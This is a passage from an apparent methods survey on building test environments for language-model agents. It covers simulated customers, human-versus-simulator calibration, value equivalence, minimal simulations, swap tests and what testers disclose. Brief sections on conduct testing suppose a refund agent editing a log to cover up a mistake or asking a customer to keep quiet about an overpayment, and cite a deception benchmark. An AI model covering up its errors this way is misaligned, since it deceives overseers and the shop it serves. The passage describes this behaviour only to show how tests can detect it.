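τ-bench, with its computed shop, simulated customer and database check, set the pattern. Yao and colleagues show the simulator a private brief and the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, and the test ends when the simulator writes a stop signal.

A brief must be written carefully to allow only one correct final database. In the water-bottle task, the shop permits only one return or exchange per order, so the customer can't have both the return and the exchanges she wants. Her brief tells her to choose whichever saves more money and to ask what each would save. The agent passes only if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else and states both savings, $54.04 and $41.64. Yao and colleagues ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on draft briefs, read the transcripts for ambiguities and rewrote the briefs.

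The simulated customers in τ-bench can only talk. In *τ²-bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) added a phone-support domain in which the customer can also act. The customer has 30 coded tools for an imitation phone, and half of the tools change its settings. In one task, a program turns on airplane mode and dislodges the SIM card before the customer complains of having no service. The agent asks about the phone's status, and the customer calls a tool to check it. Turning off airplane mode doesn't help, but reseating the SIM card restores the signal. The grader then checks that the phone is connected.

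Guiding a customer is harder than doing the job alone. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher when it controlled the phone itself than when it had to instruct the customer, and o4-mini's was 25 points higher.

The phone also gives the simulator facts it would otherwise have to invent. People who checked the transcripts found simulator errors in 47 of 100 airline conversations, 20 of 50 retail ones and 8 of 50 phone-support ones. Errors serious enough to prevent success occurred in 13%, 12% and 6% of these conversations, respectively. In all eight phone-support cases, the customer ended the conversation too early, while 15 of the airline errors involved invented or misstated details. The tools probably explain part of the difference, but the phone customers also have simpler instructions. An airline customer may have to remember a $500 limit, a seating preference and which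 passenger to drop if the fare is too high.

### Real customers in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated retail customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Eight of the nine groups had about 40 people each, and the other had 22. The American groups were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), each in three age bands. Each participant followed written instructions for four tasks and chatted with an agent running on GPT-4o.

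The researchers chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty. To measure difficulty, they ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks that had never succeeded, three that had succeeded once, and so on up to three that had succeeded all five times. This selection set the average success rate in simulation at 50%. The average with American participants was close, at 45.2%, but at some difficulty levels the gap was larger, and it ran in both directions. Tasks that always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while those that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

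To keep such differences from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues calculated a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |human success rateᵢ − simulated success rateᵢ|

Here *i* is the difficulty level and *wᵢ* is that level's share of the human conversations. The error is zero if the two rates match at every level. It was 15.1 percentage points for all American participants together.

| Participants | Age | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
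|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, AAVE | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, AAVE | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two American dialect groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The differences between countries were not significant. The low figure for the oldest AAVE speakers comes from the group of 22. Race and dialect also varied together, so the researchers can't tell which features of the conversations caused the gap. Still, a shop that tested its refund agent only on simulated customers would have no warning that the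 agent might serve some groups much worse than others.

The simulated customers also used polite words such as "please" and "thank you" more often, in 39.2% of their messages compared with 19.9% for people. They asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people. Nigerian participants asked questions in only 4.3% of theirs. Simulated customers and people sent a similar number of messages, of similar length.

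Failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people but 40% of those in simulation. They blamed the agent alone for 24% of the failures with people and 49% of those in simulation. A developer who studied only simulated failures could therefore underestimate how often real customers misunderstand a task or leave out part of it. These judgements of blame depend on the reader, however. Yao and colleagues blamed the agent for 36 of 40 failures in their own simulated retail conversations.

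Changing only the model that simulated the customer changed the agent's score. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A difference of nearly 9 points is enough to change an agent's place in a close ranking. However, each figure comes from three runs that varied by more than three points, and Sonnet 4.5's training data may have included the tasks.

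The calibration errors probably exaggerate the gap, because five runs give only a rough measure of a task's difficulty. A task with a true success rate of 30% in simulation has a 17% chance of failing all five runs and being counted as a 0% task. People would then seem to do better on it even if they behaved exactly like the simulator. This effect explains the gap at the 60% level less well, but that level contains only three tasks. A second set of simulated runs on the same 18 tasks would have shown how much of the error was due to chance.

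### Why simulated customers may be easier to serve

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* made a larger comparison, with 451 people, 165 retail and airline tasks and a GPT-5.2 agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time when people played the customer. It did better with most general-purpose models in that role, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

The researchers conclude that simulation creates an "easy mode" for agents. A simulated customer might open with her name, email address, order number and delivery date, where a person would write "hi, I want to send a kettle back". Short messages made up 1% of GPT-4o's messages and 29% of people's. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers tended to suggest another approach.

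That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. Seshadri and colleagues came closer to isolating it when they told the simulated customer to be polite only once or twice per conversation. The agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of three runs out of 90 that could easily be chance.

A simulator can also match people's results without sounding like them. In the larger study, three groups of people did the same tasks, and the calibration error between groups was 8.1 points. GPT-4o's error was close to that, at 9.6 points, although its writing style was far from human. GPT-5.1 reacted to problems more like a person than GPT-4o did, but its calibration error was 17.2 points.

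Participants also often disagreed with τ-bench's grader. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the database check failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. Either verdict can be wrong, because a customer can't see whether the agent returned the wrong item, and the database check can't distinguish a correct refusal from a failure to help. Simulated customers' opinions can't replace people's either, since GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than participants did.

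### Wrong manner and wrong facts

A simulated customer with an unrealistic manner, such as being too polite, can shift the score across a whole test even though no single conversation looks wrong. If the customer states a false fact, such as the wrong delivery date, it can ruin one run and cause the grader to count the failure against the agent.

Suppose that, according to the customer's brief, the kettle arrived on 15 March and she wants the £40 back on her card. The table shows what a program with access to the brief could detect.

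| What the simulated customer does | Type of error | What code can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an order number that isn't in the brief | Fact | The wrong number |
| Says the kettle arrived on the 14th | Fact | The wrong date, if the program can pick it out of the sentence |
| Answers "yes" when the agent reads out the wrong email address | Fact | Nothing from this message alone, because it contains no address |
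| Leaves without saying where the money should go | Fact | That she never mentioned her card, but not always whether she needed to |
| Thanks the agent in every message | Manner | A higher rate of thanks than real customers show, over many conversations |
| Gives every detail in her first message | Manner | More details per message than real customers give, over many conversations |

Code can catch many factual errors individually, but it can detect an unrealistic manner only as a pattern, by comparison with recordings of real customers. Some factual errors can be caught only by a reader who understands the conversation. The audit instructions in *ARGUS* (2026) cover false confirmations and withheld facts as well as invented order numbers. A simulated customer fails the audit if it gives a single false detail, even if the agent made a mistake first.

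Testers can also prevent some factual errors. In Thinkingbox, the benchmark of business workflows, the simulator may use only facts from its brief and the conversation, and must not treat the agent's latest message as a source of facts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* puts this rule in the simulator's prompt, so it works only if the model follows it. The coded phone in τ²-bench is a stronger safeguard for the facts it covers, because a program supplies them.

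Newer benchmarks report few serious factual errors. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) found that only 4 of 194 conversations contained errors that could prevent success, and *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found 4 incorrect replies among 312. Older and cheaper models did worse. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a test of agents that search health records, 41.8% of the simulator errors that forced a rerun were omitted conditions, and another 19.5% were premature endings. Correcting one error sometimes introduced another.

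A simulated user can seem natural and still have a serious fault. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, replayed real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps and designs. They planted ten faults in the simulated users, such as pursuing a different goal, dropping requirements or favouring one agent, and tested whether four existing methods of scoring simulators detected them. None of the methods detected more than six faults, and none detected the favouritism.

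Some measures gave simulated users higher scores when they had a fault. When Zhou and colleagues told simulated users to approve broken work, the best measure from one existing method almost always rated them above simulated users without this fault. Simulated users that ended conversations too early also looked more lifelike on some measures, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real people.

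Zhou and colleagues' own method caught all ten faults, but they also designed the faults, and they counted a fault as caught if any one of several measures detected it. One measure detected a group made up entirely of users who approved broken work, but failed when such users made up half the group or less, which is the case a tester would be more likely to face.

### Simulators modelled on real conversations

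Telling a simulated user to act more like a person has worked poorly. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model simulating a person searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Instructions to be brief and examples of real messages changed the averages, but a classifier could still easily tell real sessions from simulated ones. The wording also affected the test, because the simulated users' queries almost never retrieved the passages that real users' queries did.

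A more human persona can make the results less accurate. In the 451-person study, a prompt based on the findings brought some of the simulator's habits closer to people's, but raised its calibration error from 18 to 29 points on 50 tasks. When Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated customers a typical name and home city from each country, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians.

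Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, tried learning from recorded conversations instead. Their system, CUE, represents a real person's behavior in a conversation as a list of numbers, then turns those numbers into written instructions for the simulator and adds example messages from similar people. The paper compares simulated customers with 483 human conversations on retail and airline tasks, in which a GPT-5.2 agent had succeeded 61% of the time. The table shows by how many percentage points the agent's success rate in simulation differed from that figure. RealUserSim is an earlier method that extracts a written profile from a person's conversation.

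| Model playing the customer | No persona | RealUserSim | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 43 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 32 | 12 |

CUE helped substantially with Gemini, made no difference with GPT and made Llama worse. With all three models, RealUserSim was less accurate than using no persona. Kantharuban and Mueller therefore recommend comparing a simulator's results directly with people's, rather than assuming that the results will match because the simulator seems more human. In this comparison, CUE also had each person's completed conversation, which a tester wouldn't have for a new customer. But the gaps were similar when CUE generated new personas without those conversations.

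A single simulator may not cover the whole range of users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between simulated and real users' behaviour. The researchers combined pairs of simulators with complementary behaviours, which they describe as a first step towards closing the gap.

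### Scripts, recordings, paid participants and several models

Before language models could play customers, testers used scripts, recorded conversations and paid participants. A scripted customer gives the correct order number every time the agent asks for it, never invents a fact, and costs almost nothing to run once written. But whoever writes the script has to anticipate every question. If the refund agent asks for a photograph of the kettle and the script has no answer, the test stops being informative.

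Recorded conversations preserve how real people write and what they forget to mention. They cost little to replay, although the tester needs permission to use them and may have to remove private details. The recorded replies stop fitting once a new agent says something different from the original agent. For example, a customer's "yes, go ahead" might have approved a £40 refund, while the new agent offered store credit. OpenAI's chat simulations avoid this by stopping after the new model's first reply, so they can't test a refund conversation from start to finish.

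Paid participants can respond to anything the agent does, and only they can show whether simulated customers are accurate. But they are slow. Seshadri and colleagues allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so one pass through 165 tasks would take about 26 hours of participants' time. A simulated customer would do the same for about $10, at the $0.06 per task that τ²-bench's simulator cost with GPT-4.1. Participants also remember a task when they repeat it, and those who role-play a customer have none of their own money at stake.

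Having several models play the customer is cheap and shows whether a result depends on one of them. In *AppWorld-UL*, an agent running on GPT-5.5 scored between 39.2% and 44.5% depending on which of three models played the user. Agreement between models is limited reassurance because they can share faults. For example, most of the general-purpose simulators in the 451-person study made the agent look better than it did with people.

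That study suggests comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and checking whether the agents stay in the same order. A simulator that overrates every agent equally could still identify the better one. Few studies have tested whether the order holds. Seshadri and colleagues used only one agent, as did Kantharuban and Mueller in their main comparison. Zhou and colleagues compared rankings using 351 real sessions and six simulators. The simulator that best reproduced the ranking based on real users' reactions was not the one that imitated the users most faithfully.

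## How to decide which parts must be faithful

For a tester with a limited budget, asking which parts of the environment can change what the test measures is more useful than trying to make everything as realistic as possible. The most lifelike simulated user, for example, isn't always the one that ranks agents best. Two older ideas, one from reinforcement learning and one from robotics, show how much a tester can leave out and when that becomes unsafe.

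### Getting only the values right

An agent that plans ahead needs a model of its environment to predict where its actions will lead. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this model has to be right only about the values the agent will calculate with it. They state the requirement with the Bellman operator, which looks one step ahead:

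T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s')]

Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), *v* is a function that gives each state a value, *r* is the reward for the step, *s'* is the next state and γ is a discount on later rewards. E is the average over the actions the policy might choose and the states that might follow. A model is value equivalent to the real environment for a given set of policies and functions if both produce the same result for every policy and function in the set.

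In a test, *v* can be the chance that the run passes, with the rewards and the discount left out. Suppose the real payment service accepts 90% of refunds and declines 10%. The refund agent passes 90% of the time after an acceptance and 50% of the time after a decline, so its chance of passing before the call is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Suppose also that a simulated service always answers "pending", and the agent passes 86% of the time after that answer. The simulated service is value equivalent for this agent and this grader, even though it never accepts or declines a refund.

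The equivalence may not hold for the next agent. If a new version always fails after the service declines a refund, its real pass rate drops to 81%. The simulated service never declines a refund, so testing against it can't reveal the fault.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of adequate models or leave it unchanged. With all possible policies and functions, only the true model remains. If an environment has |S| states, |A| actions and known rewards, then *m* policies and *k* functions, all suitably independent of one another, leave a set of adequate models with at most this many dimensions:

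|S| × (|S| × |A| − m × k)

In a toy world with 10 states and three actions, the transitions have 270 free numbers. With three policies, five functions leave at most 150 of them free, and 10 functions leave none.

In a test, the policies correspond to the agents a tester might put into the environment, and the functions correspond to the outcomes a grader might score. A tester can therefore simplify much of the environment when checking one database field with one predictable agent, but very little of it when auditing an unfamiliar agent to find out what it might do wrong.

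Experiments in small environments support the principle. Grimm and colleagues trained models of a four-room maze, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task on data from random actions. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, and the advantage tended to be largest when the models had little capacity.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found the weakness that the theory predicts. MuZero is a game-playing program whose model learns to predict rewards, values and its own choices instead of what the game will show next. In three simple environments, its predictions were less accurate for actions it was less likely to take. In two of them, models saved early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later. A planner that searched the learned model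 without a bias towards familiar actions failed completely in two environments and did much worse in the third than with the true rules.

These were small neural networks, so the result applies to language-model simulators only by analogy, but it is consistent with the replay tests, in which weak agents reached situations that the simulator's training sessions had never covered. An environment tuned to an earlier agent may be inaccurate for both better and worse agents.

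### Varying whatever is not modelled

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, faced a more practical version of the problem. He was evolving neural networks to control robots, which meant testing hundreds of thousands of candidates, far too many for a real robot. An accurate simulation would have been slow to build and slow to run, so he proposed what he called minimal simulations:

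1. Choose the few interactions between robot and world that the behaviour needs, and model those.
2. Vary everything else at random from trial to trial, so widely that a controller relying on it will fail.
3. Vary the modelled interactions slightly as well, so that controllers learn to tolerate the model's errors.

The variation has to come between trials, because in earlier experiments controllers learned to exploit extra noise present in every trial and then failed on the real robot.

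In one of Jakobi's tasks, a small wheeled robot drove down the corridor of a T-shaped maze, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. Instead of modelling the junction, his simulation turned the robot through 90 degrees at the end of the first corridor and placed it in the middle of a second one. This left a solid wall behind the robot where a real maze has an opening, so the simulation made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable by setting them high in some trials, low in others, and at random in the rest.

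The whole simulation took about 300 lines of code and two small tables. Evolution ran for about four hours, whereas on the real robot it would have taken more than 17 months of continuous driving. Jakobi then put one evolved controller on the real robot, and it made the correct turn in all 60 trials. Twenty of those trials were in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

A tester could treat the refund agent the same way, carefully modelling the delivery date, the refund rule and the payment while varying the customer's name, the brand of kettle and the courier's wording. Varying those details in training should teach the agent to ignore them, as it did for the robot.

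Variation does less in a test than in Jakobi's method, which works because evolution discards the controllers that depend on the wrong things. A test leaves the agent unchanged, so if the agent relies on the courier's wording, varying that wording will make its results less steady. This is useful to know, but it doesn't make the environment more accurate.

Jakobi also acknowledges a drawback of minimal simulations, which is that a controller can't exploit features of the world that nobody thought to include. This is mostly an advantage for a robot in a maze, since it rules out tricks that work only in one particular maze, but it can defeat the purpose of a test of conduct. For example, if the tester wants to know whether the refund agent would edit a log to cover up a mistake, the environment must include a log that the agent can edit.

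Both ideas assume that the tester can predict what the agent might do. When that isn't possible, it makes sense to include more working software than the task needs, particularly near the temptation, and to record every action the environment couldn't handle. A run that ends in "unknown command" shows that the agent tried something, but not what would have happened if the command had worked. This advice is a judgement, and no experiment has established how much extra software is enough.

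### Questions to ask of each part

The first consideration is the purpose of the test, which determines which errors are serious. A skill test needs correct results and realistic error messages, since a good agent uses those messages to recover. In training, an error that raises every score equally may do no harm, but the agent will learn the wrong behavior from an error it can exploit, as Yang and colleagues showed.

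A conduct test needs a world that is believable up to the moment of choice, and the tester needs to control the situation in which the agent chooses. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, meets both needs in some of its tool-use tasks. It scripts a failure that occurs only when the agent uses a particular tool on a particular resource. All the agent's other calls run normally, so the tester doesn't have to simulate them.

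The tester can then go through the environment part by part.

| Question about the part | If the answer is yes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Does the grader read it? | Run it as code, or compare each simulated answer with a stored record | Studies: replay tests exposed many false successes in simulation |
| Do later steps depend on it? | Store the fact outside the simulator's own text | Studies, mostly of text games and small shops |
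| Does anyone know its rules? | Write them as code. If nobody does, record the real system's behaviour first | Studies: Wang and colleagues imitated Lark far more accurately from recordings than from documentation alone |
| Does one action change several facts, or facts that it doesn't name? | Run it as code | Studies: *EnvSimBench* and Saban and colleagues |
| Is its content open-ended language? | Let a model write it, but supply the facts | Mostly judgement: nobody can script every reply, but simulated people can shift the score |
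| Would a real action do harm? | Use a sandbox or a copy, and block the live service | Judgement |

A "no" to the grader question can save a lot of work. *ALRM* (2026) tests language models that write commands for a robot arm. Its quick test environment returns placeholder positions and counts any movement as successful if the command has the right format, because the researchers wanted to assess the commands, not the physics. They ran their own reference solutions in a fuller robot simulator to confirm that such commands could work. The shortcut is suitable for assessing commands, but it can't show whether an arm following them would knock over a cup.

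When considering later steps, a fact that many actions have changed is a bigger worry than one that nothing alters, even late in a run. Saban and colleagues found that models predicted 42.3% of answers correctly when the deciding event lay within the last 40 turns and 11.4% when it lay further back, but the long-range questions were mostly complicated audits. The gap disappeared when the researchers compared questions built by the same procedure. On actions that change nothing, the models did about as well at long range (45.7%) as at short range (42.6%). The overall gap is therefore not a reason to distrust simulators in every long test.

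The answers will sometimes conflict. The worst case is a part that the grader reads, that follows rules nobody knows, and that the tester can't safely call. A score from such a part isn't trustworthy, whichever simulator the tester chooses. The tester can still check something narrower, such as whether the agent looked up the delivery date before paying, by grading the list of calls instead of the outcome.

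Most of the evidence in the table is about how accurate simulators are, and much less of it shows how an inaccurate part changes the final score. Li and colleagues report in their survey that methods for checking whether an environment is correct are well developed, but that there is too little research on how to evaluate fidelity. The order of the questions and the weight each deserves are matters of judgement.

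### The refund test, part by part

Suppose the test is about skill: does the agent pay refunds that the shop owes and refuse the others?

| Part | What decides the choice | How to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Order database | The grader reads it, and one refund changes five facts | Code |
| Refund rule | The grader needs it to judge the refund | Code in the grader and a written policy for the agent. The refund tool should enforce the rule only if the shop's real tool does |
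| Clock | It settles whether the 30 days have passed | A date set by the program |
| Payment service | The grader reads it, and a real call would move money | The provider's sandbox, including the test cards that delay a refund or make it fail |
| Courier's page | The agent's decision depends on one date | A copy of the page that takes the date from a stored record. A model can write the rest |
| Customer | Nobody can list everything she might say | A model with a private brief, plus code that checks the facts it can |

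The reasons for using code are strongest for the database. The choice for the courier's page draws on the online-shop experiment, in which using real search results removed most of a simulator's failures on replay. The simulated customer is a compromise, and the tester should compare it with real people before trusting a score to be accurate within a few points.

A rough calculation shows what the database contributes. Suppose a successful refund changes eight facts: the five in the order database, two at the payment service (a new payment and a lower balance for the shop), and one at the courier (a new return label). If a simulator gets each change right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all eight right with probability *p*^8.

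| What runs as code | Changes left to the simulator | Runs free of error at 90% accuracy | Runs free of error at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 43% | 92% |
| Order database | 3 | 73% | 97% |
| Order database and payment service | 1 | 90% | 99% |

Moving only the database into code raises the share of clean runs from 43% to 73%. To reach 73% with everything simulated, the simulator would need to be correct on about 96% of changes.

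The 90% figure is probably too high for current simulators. With five independent changes, it implies that a model would get 59% of refund calls entirely right. In EnvSimBench, no model got more than 6% of five-change calls entirely right, although some of those failures came from requiring timestamps to match exactly. However, the calculation counts errors that would never affect the result.

The calculation also leaves out facts that the agent only reads. If a simulated courier page gives the delivery date as the 14th instead of the 15th, the agent may wrongly refuse the customer, and the database will correctly show that she received nothing. The date should therefore come from a stored record, even though looking it up doesn't change any data.

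Which parts must be faithful depends on the test's purpose. The double-refund test examines whether the agent admits its mistake, so the grader mainly reads what the agent writes to the shop. The exact loyalty balance hardly matters, but both refunds must appear wherever the agent might look. The tester also needs parts that the skill test could omit, such as a refund log that the agent can edit and a manager it can email. The agent might ask the customer to keep quiet about the extra £40, so her brief should cover how she would respond.

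For training, the tester could keep the date, the rule and the payment exact, and vary the rest as Jakobi did.

### Checking the choice

The most direct check is a swap test. The tester replaces one simulated part with its real or sandboxed version, keeps the agent, tasks and grader the same, and compares the scores. If the score changes, that part needed to be more faithful.

Ahlqvist and colleagues used this logic on the models in their safety audits. To find out why the revised audits of GPT-5.5 drifted from their instructions, they replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one of its three roles at a time (target, critic or judge between drafts). The audits followed their instructions again only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. The sample was only ten, but the swaps identified a cause that could not be identified from the overall score.

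Small samples are a general problem with swap tests. If the agent's true pass rate is 70% with the simulated part and 80% with the real one, the tester needs about 290 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same tasks in both versions and comparing the results task by task helps, because the averages can be equal even when ten tasks newly pass and ten newly fail. Parts that share facts, such as the refund tool and the order lookup, have to be swapped together.

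Replaying a sample of runs in the real system often takes less work. The sample should come from runs that passed, because false successes go unreported. Even if 30 replayed passes all succeed, the true share of false passes could still be nearly 10%.

If no real version of the part exists, the tester can have a different model simulate it. As with simulated customers, though, agreement between the models is only mildly reassuring.

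Computed parts need checking too. *EnvScaler* (2026) describes a check that uses two language models. The first calls the tools without seeing their code, and includes calls that should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The second reads the code, the tool's answer and the change in the state, and judges whether the tool worked correctly. The environment's quality score is the share of calls that pass. The second model can miss faults, but it at least checks the state as well as the tool's answer.

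Reading failed runs by hand catches many of the remaining errors, including the grader's. When people checked the verdicts of the language-model judges in MCP-Persona, they disagreed with 82 of 970, or about 8%.

The people who inspect the runs should check passes as well as failures. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs, and an environment fault spoiled six of the passes and four of the failures. Removing all ten spoiled runs leaves 54 passes out of 90, which is still 60%. Removing only the four spoiled failures leaves 60 passes out of 96, or 62.5%, and the agent appears to have improved. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* rightly separates failed tasks from invalid runs, but testers should write down the rule for invalid runs before they see the scores.

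### What to disclose

Readers can't judge a score without knowing what stood behind the agent's tools. In robotics, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) recommends that anyone presenting a model of the world declare a "decision contract". The contract states the tasks, the kind of agent, the actions it can take, the number of steps, the setting in which it will run, and the use of the model, such as planning, safety testing or producing training data. For a test of a language-model agent, a useful disclosure would add:

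- how the tester supplied each part, and where its starting facts came from
- the simulator's name, version, settings and full prompt
- what the environment returned when the agent tried something unsupported
- the results of any swap or replay tests, with the number of runs, and which parts nobody checked
- how many runs the tester excluded, under what rule, and the score with and without them.

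Records matter as much as descriptions, because companies change or withdraw the models they serve. Saban and colleagues released every model's answers and the judge's decisions, so other researchers can recompute the scores without running the models again. Testers of a conduct benchmark have a reason to withhold some of these records, since a future model might train on the published scenarios. They could give the full records to an outside auditor instead.

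The core of the refund agent's disclosure could fit in a paragraph. Code ran the order database and the clock, the payment provider's sandbox handled refunds, and a named model played the customer from a private brief. Of 206 runs, the testers excluded six in which the customer contradicted her brief. The agent passed 164 of the remaining 200 (82%). Counting the excluded runs, it passed 166 of 206 (81%). Of 30 passing runs replayed in a staging copy of the shop's live software, 29 succeeded again. Nobody compared the simulated customer with real shoppers, so the agent's pass rate with real shoppers could be higher or lower.
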